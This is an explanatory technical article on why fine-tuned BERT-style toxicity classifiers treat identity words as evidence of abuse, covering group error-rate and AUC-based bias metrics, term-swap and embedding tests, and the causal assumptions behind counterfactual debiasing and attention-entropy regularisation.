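# Causal debiasing and attention-entropy regularisation in BERT-style text classifiers

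## Why a fine-tuned classifier treats identity words as evidence

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads text and returns the probability that it is abusive. Platforms and researchers use these classifiers to find hate speech among more comments than people could read. The usual way to build one is to take BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a relative such as RoBERTa, ALBERT or the smaller DistilBERT, and train it further (fine-tune it) on comments that people have labelled. These BERT-style classifiers do well on average, but they repeatedly mistake harmless text for abuse because it contains identity words. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "As a Muslim woman, I agree", which a fine-tuned model can flag as hate speech purely because it contains "Muslim"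 and "woman".

Both words are identity terms, meaning words that name or mark a social group, and the rest of the sentence is not hostile. The classifier has learned a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data even though the feature is not a reason for the label.

The problem persists in recent work. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from news sites and got an overall error rate of 5.4%. Compared with comments that mention no group, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people and about 17 points higher on comments that mention gay or lesbian people. Those subgroups are small (276 and 129 test comments), so the gaps are rough estimates. But the model also tended to rank harmless comments about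 these groups too close to toxic comments that mention no group, as one would expect if the group's name itself raised the score.

Two families of methods are used during training to break the link between identity words and the predicted label. Causal debiasing intervenes on the identity words, and attention-entropy regularisation changes how the network combines words.

### How a BERT-style classifier reaches a verdict

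BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard-size model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, they hid some of the tokens in 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and adjusted the network's 110 million parameters until it could predict the missing tokens from the words on both sides. This stage used no human labels. In fine-tuning, a developer adds a small classification layer on top and trains the whole network on labelled examples.

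Every input begins with an extra token, known as CLS, that stands for no word. The network updates its vector layer by layer along with all the others, and the classification layer reads only the final CLS vector, $C$. It multiplies $C$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and turns the result into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the label the human annotator chose. The loss is large when the model is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector $C$ is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore determines what information $C$ holds, and the loss it minimises depends only on $p_y$, regardless of which words produced that probability.

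Words reach the CLS vector through self-attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The model compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and uses the results to mix the values:

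$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, so each token's weights sum to 1. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel with separate matrices, and joins their outputs. Standard BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. A residual connection then adds the token's old vector to the result. After that, a small feed-forward network with its own residual connection transforms each token separately.

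An attention weight only partly determines how much a word contributes to the output. A weight of 0.1 on a large value vector can change the output more than a weight of 0.5 on a small one. The residual connection also carries each token's own vector forward, whatever the attention weights are.

Large language models can do the same job from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. Encoders, the class of model that includes BERT, remain in use largely because they are cheap. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) put the cost of sorting a million news items by topic at $6 to $10 with fine-tuned encoders and $276 to $1,272 with prompted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The encoders were also more accurate, though this was not a toxicity task and both prompted models now have stronger successors. On hate speech, the better model depends on the dataset.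 *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) found that a DistilBERT trained on one dataset's own labels beat GPT-6 Sol at separating hateful, offensive and normal posts in that dataset (0.63 against 0.60 on macro-F1, a score that weights each class equally). On another dataset, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.90 and DistilBERT 0.80. DistilBERT also did poorly on test cases from outside its training data, where one version scored 0.27.

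### Why training rewards the shortcut

Suppose that 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 60% of those that contain the word "gay" are. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are the natural scale for this evidence because a classification layer with two labels computes them directly as a weighted sum of the numbers in $C$. The log-odds of toxicity are $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ for an average comment and $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx +0.4$ for a comment containing "gay". The word therefore raises the log-odds by 2.6, which multiplies the odds by 13.5 and brings the estimated probability above 50%.

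Cross-entropy loss rewards a model for treating the identity word as evidence. A model that ignored the word and predicted 10% for every comment containing it would have an average loss of about 1.42 on those comments, while one that predicted 60% would have a loss of 0.67. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, will find an improvement of that size if no better one is available. But a classifier that relied on the word alone, with a cut-off at 50%, would flag every harmless comment that contains it.

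These figures are close to real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) defined the problem for text classifiers. The researchers, at Google's Jigsaw unit, worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and noticed that their early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In their data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, and the last column below is calculated from that base rate using Bayes' rule.

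| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied toxic share among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The percentages for the rarer terms are heavily rounded, so their values in the last column are approximate. Still, the imbalance varies a lot between terms. "Gay" is a strong cue in this corpus and "feminist" is no cue at all, so whether an identity term becomes a shortcut depends on the word and the dataset.

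A model that made perfect use of the rest of each sentence would gain nothing from the identity word. But using context is harder to learn, and the examples that would force the model to learn it are scarce. By the same arithmetic, Dixon and colleagues had roughly 640 training comments containing "gay", of which perhaps 270 were harmless. They concluded that with so little data, the model gets no error signal that would force it to distinguish harmless uses from toxic ones. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same source and has the same imbalance, so the shortcut scores well there too.

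Dixon and colleagues called the result unintended bias, which they defined as a model performing better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others. They distinguished it from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the bias silences people who write the word "gay". If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing that word may appear sooner than others.

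### Where the imbalance comes from

Much of the association between identity words and hate enters when researchers collect the data. Hateful posts are rare, so annotators working from a random sample must read many harmless posts to find each hateful one. According to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), a report on a shared task in hate speech detection, most datasets therefore start from keywords or hashtags that their makers associate with hate. When researchers search for abuse of a group, the group's name appears mostly in abusive posts. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, links this kind of sampling to a skewed picture of the targeted groups and, in turn, to biased detectors. Attanasio and colleagues scored three hate speech datasets from 0 to 1 on how closely their topics follow their search keywords. All three scored above 0.85, where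 anything above 0.7 indicates high selection bias.

Better sampling would not remove all of the imbalance, because people do aim abuse at gay people and Muslims, and even a perfectly random sample of comments would reflect that. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) list the make-up of the online user pool as one possible source of the bias, along with the choice of items and the labellers' prejudices. Even when the correlation reflects real abuse, it does not justify calling a given sentence hateful.

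The evidence on annotators concerns dialect more than identity terms. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem lay in the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found substantial racial bias in every dataset they tested and suspected that both data collection and annotators contributed. Annotators probably misjudge some sentences with identity terms in the same way, though the dialect studies do not show this directly.

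Before fine-tuning, a model is pretrained to predict hidden words from their neighbours, so it picks up the associations that words like "Muslim" and "woman" have in its source text. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which pretrained language models reproduced and amplified stereotypes from their training data. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so even if a developer balanced the labelled comments perfectly, the network could already associate some identity terms with one label.

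### Two hypotheses about where the shortcut sits

Dixon and colleagues tested whether the imbalance in the labelled data was the cause. They trained the same network on three datasets: the original comments, the originals plus 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, and the originals plus 4,620 passages picked at random. They chose the targeted passages so that the toxic share of texts containing each term matched that of the whole dataset. They matched short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. Then they tested the models on template sentences that differed only in the identity term. The targeted passages cut the variation in false positive rates between terms by 29%. The random ones increased it by 5%, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

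That is good evidence that the imbalance is a cause, but weaker evidence that it is the only one, since most of the variation remained. Encyclopedia prose may be a poor substitute for harmless comments, or something besides word counts may contribute to the variation. The experiment also used convolutional networks, an older design without self-attention, so it could not show what part attention plays in BERT.

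Causal debiasing is based on the hypothesis that the shortcut comes from the training data, where identity words and labels occur together too often. It changes the identity term in a text, keeps the other words and the label, and trains the model to give the same answer. Causal-Debias, a method from 2023, also penalises unequal losses across groups.

Attention-entropy regularisation is based on the idea that the shortcut arises inside the network, when tokens concentrate their attention on a few words, which lets single terms determine the classification. Attanasio and colleagues proposed EAR, which adds a term to the loss that rewards attention spread over more of the sentence.

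Swapping words requires a list of words chosen in advance, and a list that covers only gender won't address religious bias. Entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR) needs no list, but it leaves the training data unchanged. If 60% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, treating the word as evidence of toxicity still lowers the classification loss.

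## Measuring group bias and accuracy before training

Whether either family of methods works depends on the measure used, because the usual measures often give conflicting results for the same model. In side-by-side experiments, some methods reduced one measure while increasing another. It is safer to choose the measure before training, since a developer who chooses after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the method look good.

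### Error rates by group

A site that uses a toxicity classifier sets a threshold and treats every comment that scores above it as toxic. A false positive is a harmless comment above the threshold, and a false negative is a toxic comment below it. For the comments that mention group $g$, of which a share $\pi_g$ is toxic, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and accuracy are:

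$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{harmless comments flagged}}{\text{all harmless comments}}, \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_g = \frac{\text{toxic comments missed}}{\text{all toxic comments}}$$

$$\mathrm{Accuracy}_g = 1 - \pi_g\,\mathrm{FNR}_g - (1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

A group gap is the difference between groups in one of these rates. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments about each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
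|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 300 | 100 | |
| Harmless comments | 700 | 900 | |
| False positive rate | 10% (70 comments) | 4% (36 comments) | 6 points |
| False negative rate | 20% (60 comments) | 30% (30 comments) | 10 points |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 93.4% | 6.4 points |

The model is less accurate on comments about group A, and it flags harmless comments about group A at two and a half times the rate for group B. But it misses a larger share of the abuse that mentions group B, which the accuracy gap alone would not show.

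If a developer equalises the errors so that both groups have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, accuracy still differs, at 87.0% for group A and 89.0% for group B. This is because the model errs more often on toxic comments than on harmless ones, and a larger share of group A's comments are toxic. Groups can also have equal accuracy but unequal error rates. If group B's false negative rate were 40%, its accuracy would be 87.0%, the same as group A's, although the model would miss twice the share of toxic comments. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, also depends on the share of all comments that are toxic. With error rates of 10% and 20% in both groups, it would be 77% for group A and 47% for group B.

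Small gaps in error rates can be noise. In the table, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in false positive rates runs from about 3 to 9 points. The interval for false negative rates is wider, from about 0 to 20 points, because group B has only 100 toxic comments. Wang and colleagues compared debiasing methods for hate speech detection and tried to use group gaps on a validation set (500 comments for race and gender, 200 for religion) to predict which models would have the smallest gaps on the test set. The predicted ranking was no better than chance.

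With more than two groups, researchers need some way to combine the gaps. Wang and colleagues add up each group's distance from the average:

$$\mathrm{Disp} = \sum_{g \in G} \left|\,\mathrm{metric}_g - \overline{\mathrm{metric}}\,\right|$$

With two groups, each lies half the gap away from the average, so the sum of these distances equals the gap. With three groups, the sum lies between 1 and 1⅓ times the largest gap. For example, false positive rates of 4%, 7% and 10% give a disparity of 6 points, while 4%, 4% and 10% give 8, though the largest gap is 6 points in both cases. On one dataset, Wang and colleagues' untreated BERT had an accuracy disparity of 3.3 points for gender (two groups) and 18.1 for religion (three). The largest gap between two religions could therefore be as small as 13.6 points. That is still much larger than the gender gap, but the two published figures are not on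 the same scale.

Averaging across groups can hide a gap between them. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared white people with the mean of the Black and Asian groups. If the false positive rate were 10% for comments about Black people, 2% for Asian people and 6% for white people, the measured gap would be zero.

Gaps between groups also need to be reported with a measure of overall performance. A classifier that labels every comment harmless detects no abuse, yet it has no gap in either error rate and is 92% accurate on a dataset where 8% of comments are toxic.

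### Measures that need no threshold

Error rates apply to one threshold, and another site may choose a different one. Borkan and colleagues therefore built their measures on AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Write $D^+_g$ and $D^-_g$ for the toxic and harmless comments that mention group $g$, $D^+$ and $D^-$ for those that do not (the background), and $s$ for the score of a comment drawn at random from a set:

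$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = P\big(s(D^+_g) > s(D^-_g)\big)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P\big(s(D^+) > s(D^-_g)\big), \qquad \text{BNSP AUC} = P\big(s(D^+_g) > s(D^-)\big)$$

BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") falls when harmless comments about the group score as high as toxic comments about other things, which leads to false positives. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") falls when toxic comments about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives.

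Suppose a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.75 and a toxic one 0.9, while two toxic background comments score 0.7 and 0.8. Subgroup AUC is 1.0 because the toxic comment about gay people scores higher than the harmless one. BPSN AUC is 0.5 because the harmless comment scores higher than one of the two toxic background comments.

Borkan and colleagues simulated several faults to see which measures would respond:

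| Simulated fault | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's scores slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Group's scores far too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Group's scores far too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Toxic and harmless overlap within the group | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Group's scores more spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three measures nearly or entirely miss the slight upward shift because some threshold would still separate toxic from harmless comments in every group, but the site may not be using that threshold. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues added the Average Equality Gap, which compares the scores of the group's toxic comments with those of the background's toxic comments, and does the same for harmless comments. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the ideal, and was 0.42 for the slight shift. But it stayed near zero when the group's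 scores were only more spread out.

Averaging over identity terms can erase the distinction between BPSN and BNSP. Attanasio and colleagues report both as averages on test sets in which the background for each term consists of texts about the other terms. If every term has equally many texts, the two averages are equal, because both compare toxic texts about one term with harmless texts about another, over all pairs of terms. For untreated BERT on their English misogyny test, both were 66.62%. Such an average can show that the model treats terms differently, but only the figures for single terms show the direction of the error.

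### Swapping the identity term

To measure individual unfairness, a tester replaces the identity term in a single text with another group's and records how much the prediction changes. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) give the example of "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. A model that gave the first a 98% probability of being hateful and the second 10% would be plainly unfair.

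Wang and colleagues define it for a text $x$ about group $g$, where $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted and $x^{(g')}$ is the text rewritten for group $g'$:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

They then average this over the test set. The measure needs no toxicity labels, and it isolates the effect of the group word. But with three groups, score changes in opposite directions cancel. If a comment about Muslims scores 0.6, and its Christian and Jewish versions score 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives zero. The measure also leaves out the threshold. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 can affect what happens to a comment, even though a change from 0.60 to 0.95 may not.

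The result also depends on whether the swapped texts make sense. Bauer and colleagues kept only swaps that GPT-2, an older language model, scored as at least as probable as the original. Ungrammatical Dutch still passed this filter, and so did "coming out as young", swapped from "coming out as female". Another method, which picks replacements from lists sorted by grammar and type of group, turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". If a model's output changes on a sentence like that, the cause may be the nonsense rather than the change of group.

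A model can pass every swap test and still have group gaps, because people write different things about different groups. For example, a classifier that ignores identity terms completely has an individual unfairness of exactly zero. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about violence and 2% of other harmless comments. If violence is the topic of 40% of the harmless comments about one group and 10% of those about another, the false positive rates are 9.2% and 3.8%.

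Elsafoury and colleagues found that the measured gaps between groups depend on the test comments. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on about 160,000 comments and measured gaps on ordinary test comments. Then they built a balanced test set of 55,476 comments by swapping identity terms, so that every group had the same comments. On that set, a model that ignored the terms would have no gaps. The gaps shrank in 19 of 27 comparisons. For BERT and gender, the gap in the share of toxic comments caught fell from 11.1 points to 3.6. But some gaps grew, including this one for religion in all three models. The ordinary comments must have hidden part of the models' reaction to religious terms.

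Swap tests and group gaps therefore measure different things, and their results can differ widely. In Wang and colleagues' tests, swapping gender terms moved untreated BERT's predictions by 0.66 percentage points on average, but false negative rates for the same two groups differed by 12 points.

### Tests on embeddings

Some tests check the pretrained model for stereotypes without using the classification task. They take little work to run because they need no labelled comments, and they remain common. *RobustDebias* (2026), for example, uses the two best known, SEAT and CrowS-Pairs.

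SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, comes from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). It places words in sentences with almost no content of their own, such as "This is a ___", and compares the vectors (embeddings) that the model produces. Let $A$ and $A'$ be sentences with male and female words, and $T$ and $T'$ sentences with, say, science and arts words. The test calculates how much closer each sentence $t$ is to the male words than to the female ones, using cosine similarity, and then the effect size $d$:

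$$c(t) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(t,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{a' \in A'}\cos(t,a'), \qquad d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t \in T} c(t) - \operatorname{mean}_{t' \in T'} c(t')}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $c$ over $T$ and $T'$ together. A $d$ of zero means no measured association. According to the 2019 paper, the results might not hold beyond the specific words and sentences tested, or carry over to applications.

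*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) is a set of 1,508 sentence pairs, written by US crowdworkers, that covers nine types of bias. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify the group. The score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotypical sentence as more likely, and the ideal is 50%.

Neither test involves a decision about toxicity, so their value for a toxicity classifier depends on whether they predict its errors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked this for WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT is based. They altered older embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, to make them more or less biased, then used them to train systems for hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Across hundreds of models, they found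 no consistent relationship between WEAT and the gaps in precision or recall. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was positive when they altered the finished embeddings and negative when they altered the embeddings' training text.

One objection is that WEAT's word lists did not match the tasks. For example, one list links gender with maths and the arts, which have little to do with abuse on Twitter. Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the experiment in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, using words from each task's own data. The objection held for coreference, where the correlations rose from around zero to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech detection, they stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the positions of single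 words in the embedding space are of little use in predicting how a tweet will be classified.

In BERT and its relatives, bias measured before fine-tuning is also only weakly linked to bias afterwards. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models. Scores on an embedding test related to SEAT had correlations of −0.12 for gender, −0.06 for race and 0.28 for religion with differences in false positive rates on a toxicity task. After they rebuilt the test around toxic words, the correlations were 0.04, 0.08 and 0.42. Fine-tuning probably weakens the link. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, found that models debiased before fine-tuning relearned social biases from the task's texts and labels.

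There is some evidence on the other side. On their balanced test set, Elsafoury and colleagues found that higher CrowS-Pairs scores went with larger gaps for every model and type of bias. But *lower* SEAT scores also went with larger gaps, and on ordinary comments they found no consistent pattern. Three models gave too few data points to settle the question. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that bias does carry over when the same measure applies before and after, but it studied large language models that users prompt without fine-tuning, which is a different way of using a model. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found the opposite, as its title indicates.

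SEAT and CrowS-Pairs can describe a pretrained model, but they are a poor basis for choosing a toxicity classifier. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports CrowS-Pairs scores separately from the gaps on actual tasks, which is a better practice.

### Template sentences and real comments

Measuring errors on the task requires test texts that mention each group. Testers can create these from templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___", filling the blank with each identity term in turn. Every term then appears in the same sentences, half of them hateful, so any difference in errors between terms comes from the terms themselves. There is little doubt about the labels, and rare terms get as many examples as common ones. The best-known set has 77,000 texts and 50 terms.

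Template sentences are also unlike anything in the training data. In Attanasio and colleagues' experiments, untreated BERT did well on real Italian posts about women, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84% for the hateful class. On Italian templates, its subgroup AUC was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. A model that cannot tell hateful templates from harmless ones has a problem larger than identity bias, and the bias measures do not separate the two.

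To get realistic texts, Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums, and crowdworkers labelled the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. People can recognise references that no word list would catch, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Overall, 8% of comments were toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention homosexuality. As the worked example showed, such differences make accuracy misleading for comparing groups, but error rates and AUC can still be used.

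Perspective, Jigsaw's publicly available toxicity classifier, was tested on both templates and real comments. Scores were lower on the real comments and varied more between groups. On templates, the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.57 for "gay" but 0.99 for "black", suggesting almost no bias for the second word. On real comments, however, the classifier's bias towards toxicity was among the strongest for comments mentioning Black people. A later version, trained on extra harmless text, raised the template score for "gay" to 0.84, but on real comments the improvement was clear only for those under 100 characters.

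Real comments are also imperfect test data, because crowdworkers mislabel some of them, and Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to select part of the sample so that enough comments would mention an identity. Templates are still useful for quickly checking whether a classifier reacts strongly to single words, including words too rare to test otherwise. The main measurement should use comments from the site where the classifier will run.

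### Which error, and at what threshold

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that both errors do harm in hate speech detection, because false positives censor harmless posts and false negatives let abuse of minorities through. In the worked example, automatic deletion would do more damage to conversations about group A, but if moderators check every flagged comment first, the missed abuse of group B matters more.

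Group labels in these datasets record which group a comment mentions, and its author may not belong to that group. A gap in false positive rates therefore measures how freely people can talk about a group. Measuring how often the group's own members have their posts removed would require information about authors, or at least dialect.

Changing the threshold can create or remove a gap between groups even if the model stays the same. Suppose harmless comments about group A have scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, and those about group B from 0.1 to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 25% of the harmless comments about group A and none of those about group B. At 0.65, it flags no harmless comments about either group, but it may also miss more abuse. Borkan and colleagues left the choice of threshold as an open problem. A site can't make that choice by formula, because it depends on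 how many wrongly deleted comments the site will accept for each abusive one it catches.

A site can write down its limits on group bias and missed abuse before training. For example, it might set the threshold so that the model flags 2% of all harmless comments, and require a false positive rate below 4% for every group with at least 1,000 harmless test comments. With 1,000 comments, a measured rate of 4% is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points. The site would also need to limit how much more abuse the new model may miss, overall and for each group.

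## Deciding whether an identity word should affect the label

Causal debiasing trains a classifier to give the same answer when one identity term replaces another. This helps only if the correct answer is the same. "I went to lunch with my gay friend" stays harmless if the friend is straight, Muslim or Dutch, so a classifier whose score jumps has made a mistake. But replacing a slur with a neutral word can turn abuse into an ordinary remark, and then the score should change. Developers can't decide such cases from a causal graph, but the graph does show what they assume when they copy the label from one version to the other.

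### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A may cause B. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one because it rules out a direct effect, as Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*.

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together, even if neither affects the other. Suppose a site has 2,000 comments in heated threads, half of them toxic, and 8,000 in calm threads, 5% of them toxic. The word "gay" appears in 10% of the comments in heated threads and 1% of those in calm threads, but within each type of thread, comments with the word are toxic as often as comments without it.

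| | Comments with "gay" | Of these, toxic | Comments without it | Of these, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated threads | 200 | 100 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Calm threads | 80 | 4 | 7,920 | 396 |
| All | 280 | 104 (37%) | 9,720 | 1,296 (13%) |

The causal graph is $N \leftarrow H \rightarrow Y$, where $N$ is the presence of the identity word, $H$ is the type of thread and $Y$ is toxicity. The path from $N$ to $Y$ is called a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow pointing into $N$. It creates a correlation between the word and toxicity even though the word has no effect on toxicity.

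The do-operator separates correlation from effect. $P(Y \mid N=1)$ is the toxic share of comments that happen to contain the word, here 37%. $P(Y \mid do(N=1))$ is the toxic share there would be if someone inserted the word into every comment, regardless of the thread. An intervention of this kind removes the arrows into $N$. The adjustment formula calculates its result from ordinary data:

$$P(Y \mid do(N=n)) = \sum_h P(Y \mid N=n, H=h)\,P(H=h)$$

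This gives $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 14\%$ with the word and also 14% without it, so the effect is zero. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions for $H$, which must block every backdoor path and must not include anything that $N$ causes.

No dataset can show that $H$ covers every confounder. The formula also requires comments of each type both with and without the word. Feder and colleagues point out that these are hard to find because text varies in so many ways that close matches are rare. Debiasing methods avoid this problem by creating the missing comment and giving it an assumed label.

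### The graph behind Causal-Debias

Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Debias*, assume that every text $X$ consists of two parts that do not overlap. The causal factors $C$ determine the label $Y$, and the non-causal factors $N$ are everything else:

$$C \rightarrow X \leftarrow N, \qquad C \rightarrow Y, \qquad C \leftrightarrow N$$

The double-headed arrow stands for an association whose cause the graph does not specify. Because of this association, $N$ can predict the label through the path $N \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, although it has no arrow to $Y$. The key condition is $Y \perp N \mid C$, which means that once $C$ is known, $N$ carries no further information about the label.

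Whether a word belongs to $C$ depends on the task. In sentiment classification, words such as "good" and "bad" belong to $C$, and pronouns belong to $N$. When the task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to, the pronoun belongs to $C$.

The training data contain only texts and labels, so they cannot confirm that texts divide in this way, that identity terms belong to $N$, or that $N$ has no arrow to $Y$. In practice, the developer puts identity terms in $N$ by writing the word list.

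Zhou and colleagues list four possible relationships between $C$ and $N$: the two are independent, $C$ affects $N$, $N$ affects $C$, or a hidden variable affects both. If $N$ affects $C$, changing the identity term also changes the part of the text that determines the label. For example, replacing "Tourists" with "Moroccans" in "Tourists should go home" turns a complaint about crowds into a demand for expulsion. The condition $Y \perp N \mid C$ can still hold in that case, but it no longer justifies copying the label to the edited text.

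Zhou and colleagues tested their method on film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability and question answering. Changing "he" to "she" in "proves once again he hasn't lost his touch" does not change the sentiment. None of the three tasks involves labelling abuse, where the annotator's judgement can depend on which group is attacked.

### Swaps that keep the label and swaps that change it

There is direct evidence that swapping identity words in harmless comments usually doesn't change the label. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) took 200 comments that mentioned Islam and that at most 10% of annotators had considered toxic. They replaced the Islamic terms with Christian ones and, separately, deleted them, and three of the researchers judged the results. By majority vote, all the swapped comments and 99.5% of those with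 deletions kept their label. The researchers excluded toxic comments because removing a slur made many of them harmless.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use the term asymmetric counterfactuals for pairs of sentences that differ only in an identity word but deserve different labels. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since only "gay" is a common insult. They expected most such pairs to start from a toxic comment, though a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when "black" is replaced with "white".

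Stereotypes and history create more of these pairs. Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, discuss a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, which remains hateful if it names Hispanics instead but makes little sense if it names women. Bauer and colleagues note that in Dutch, "Turks" is a more natural replacement for "Moroccans" than "Germans" is, because Turks often face this kind of discrimination in the Netherlands. Replacing "Jews" with "Swedes" in a sneering remark about ovens removes the reference to the Holocaust.

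Under some definitions, the label depends on who is targeted. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, quote the European Union's code of conduct, which defines hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Under this definition, a call to attack Muslims is hate speech, but replacing "Muslims" with "landlords" or "women" would change the label because neither group is defined by a listed characteristic. Garg and colleagues used a definition of toxicity that mentions no target: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Omitting the arrow from $N$ to $Y$ is therefore easier to defend for toxicity than for hate speech.

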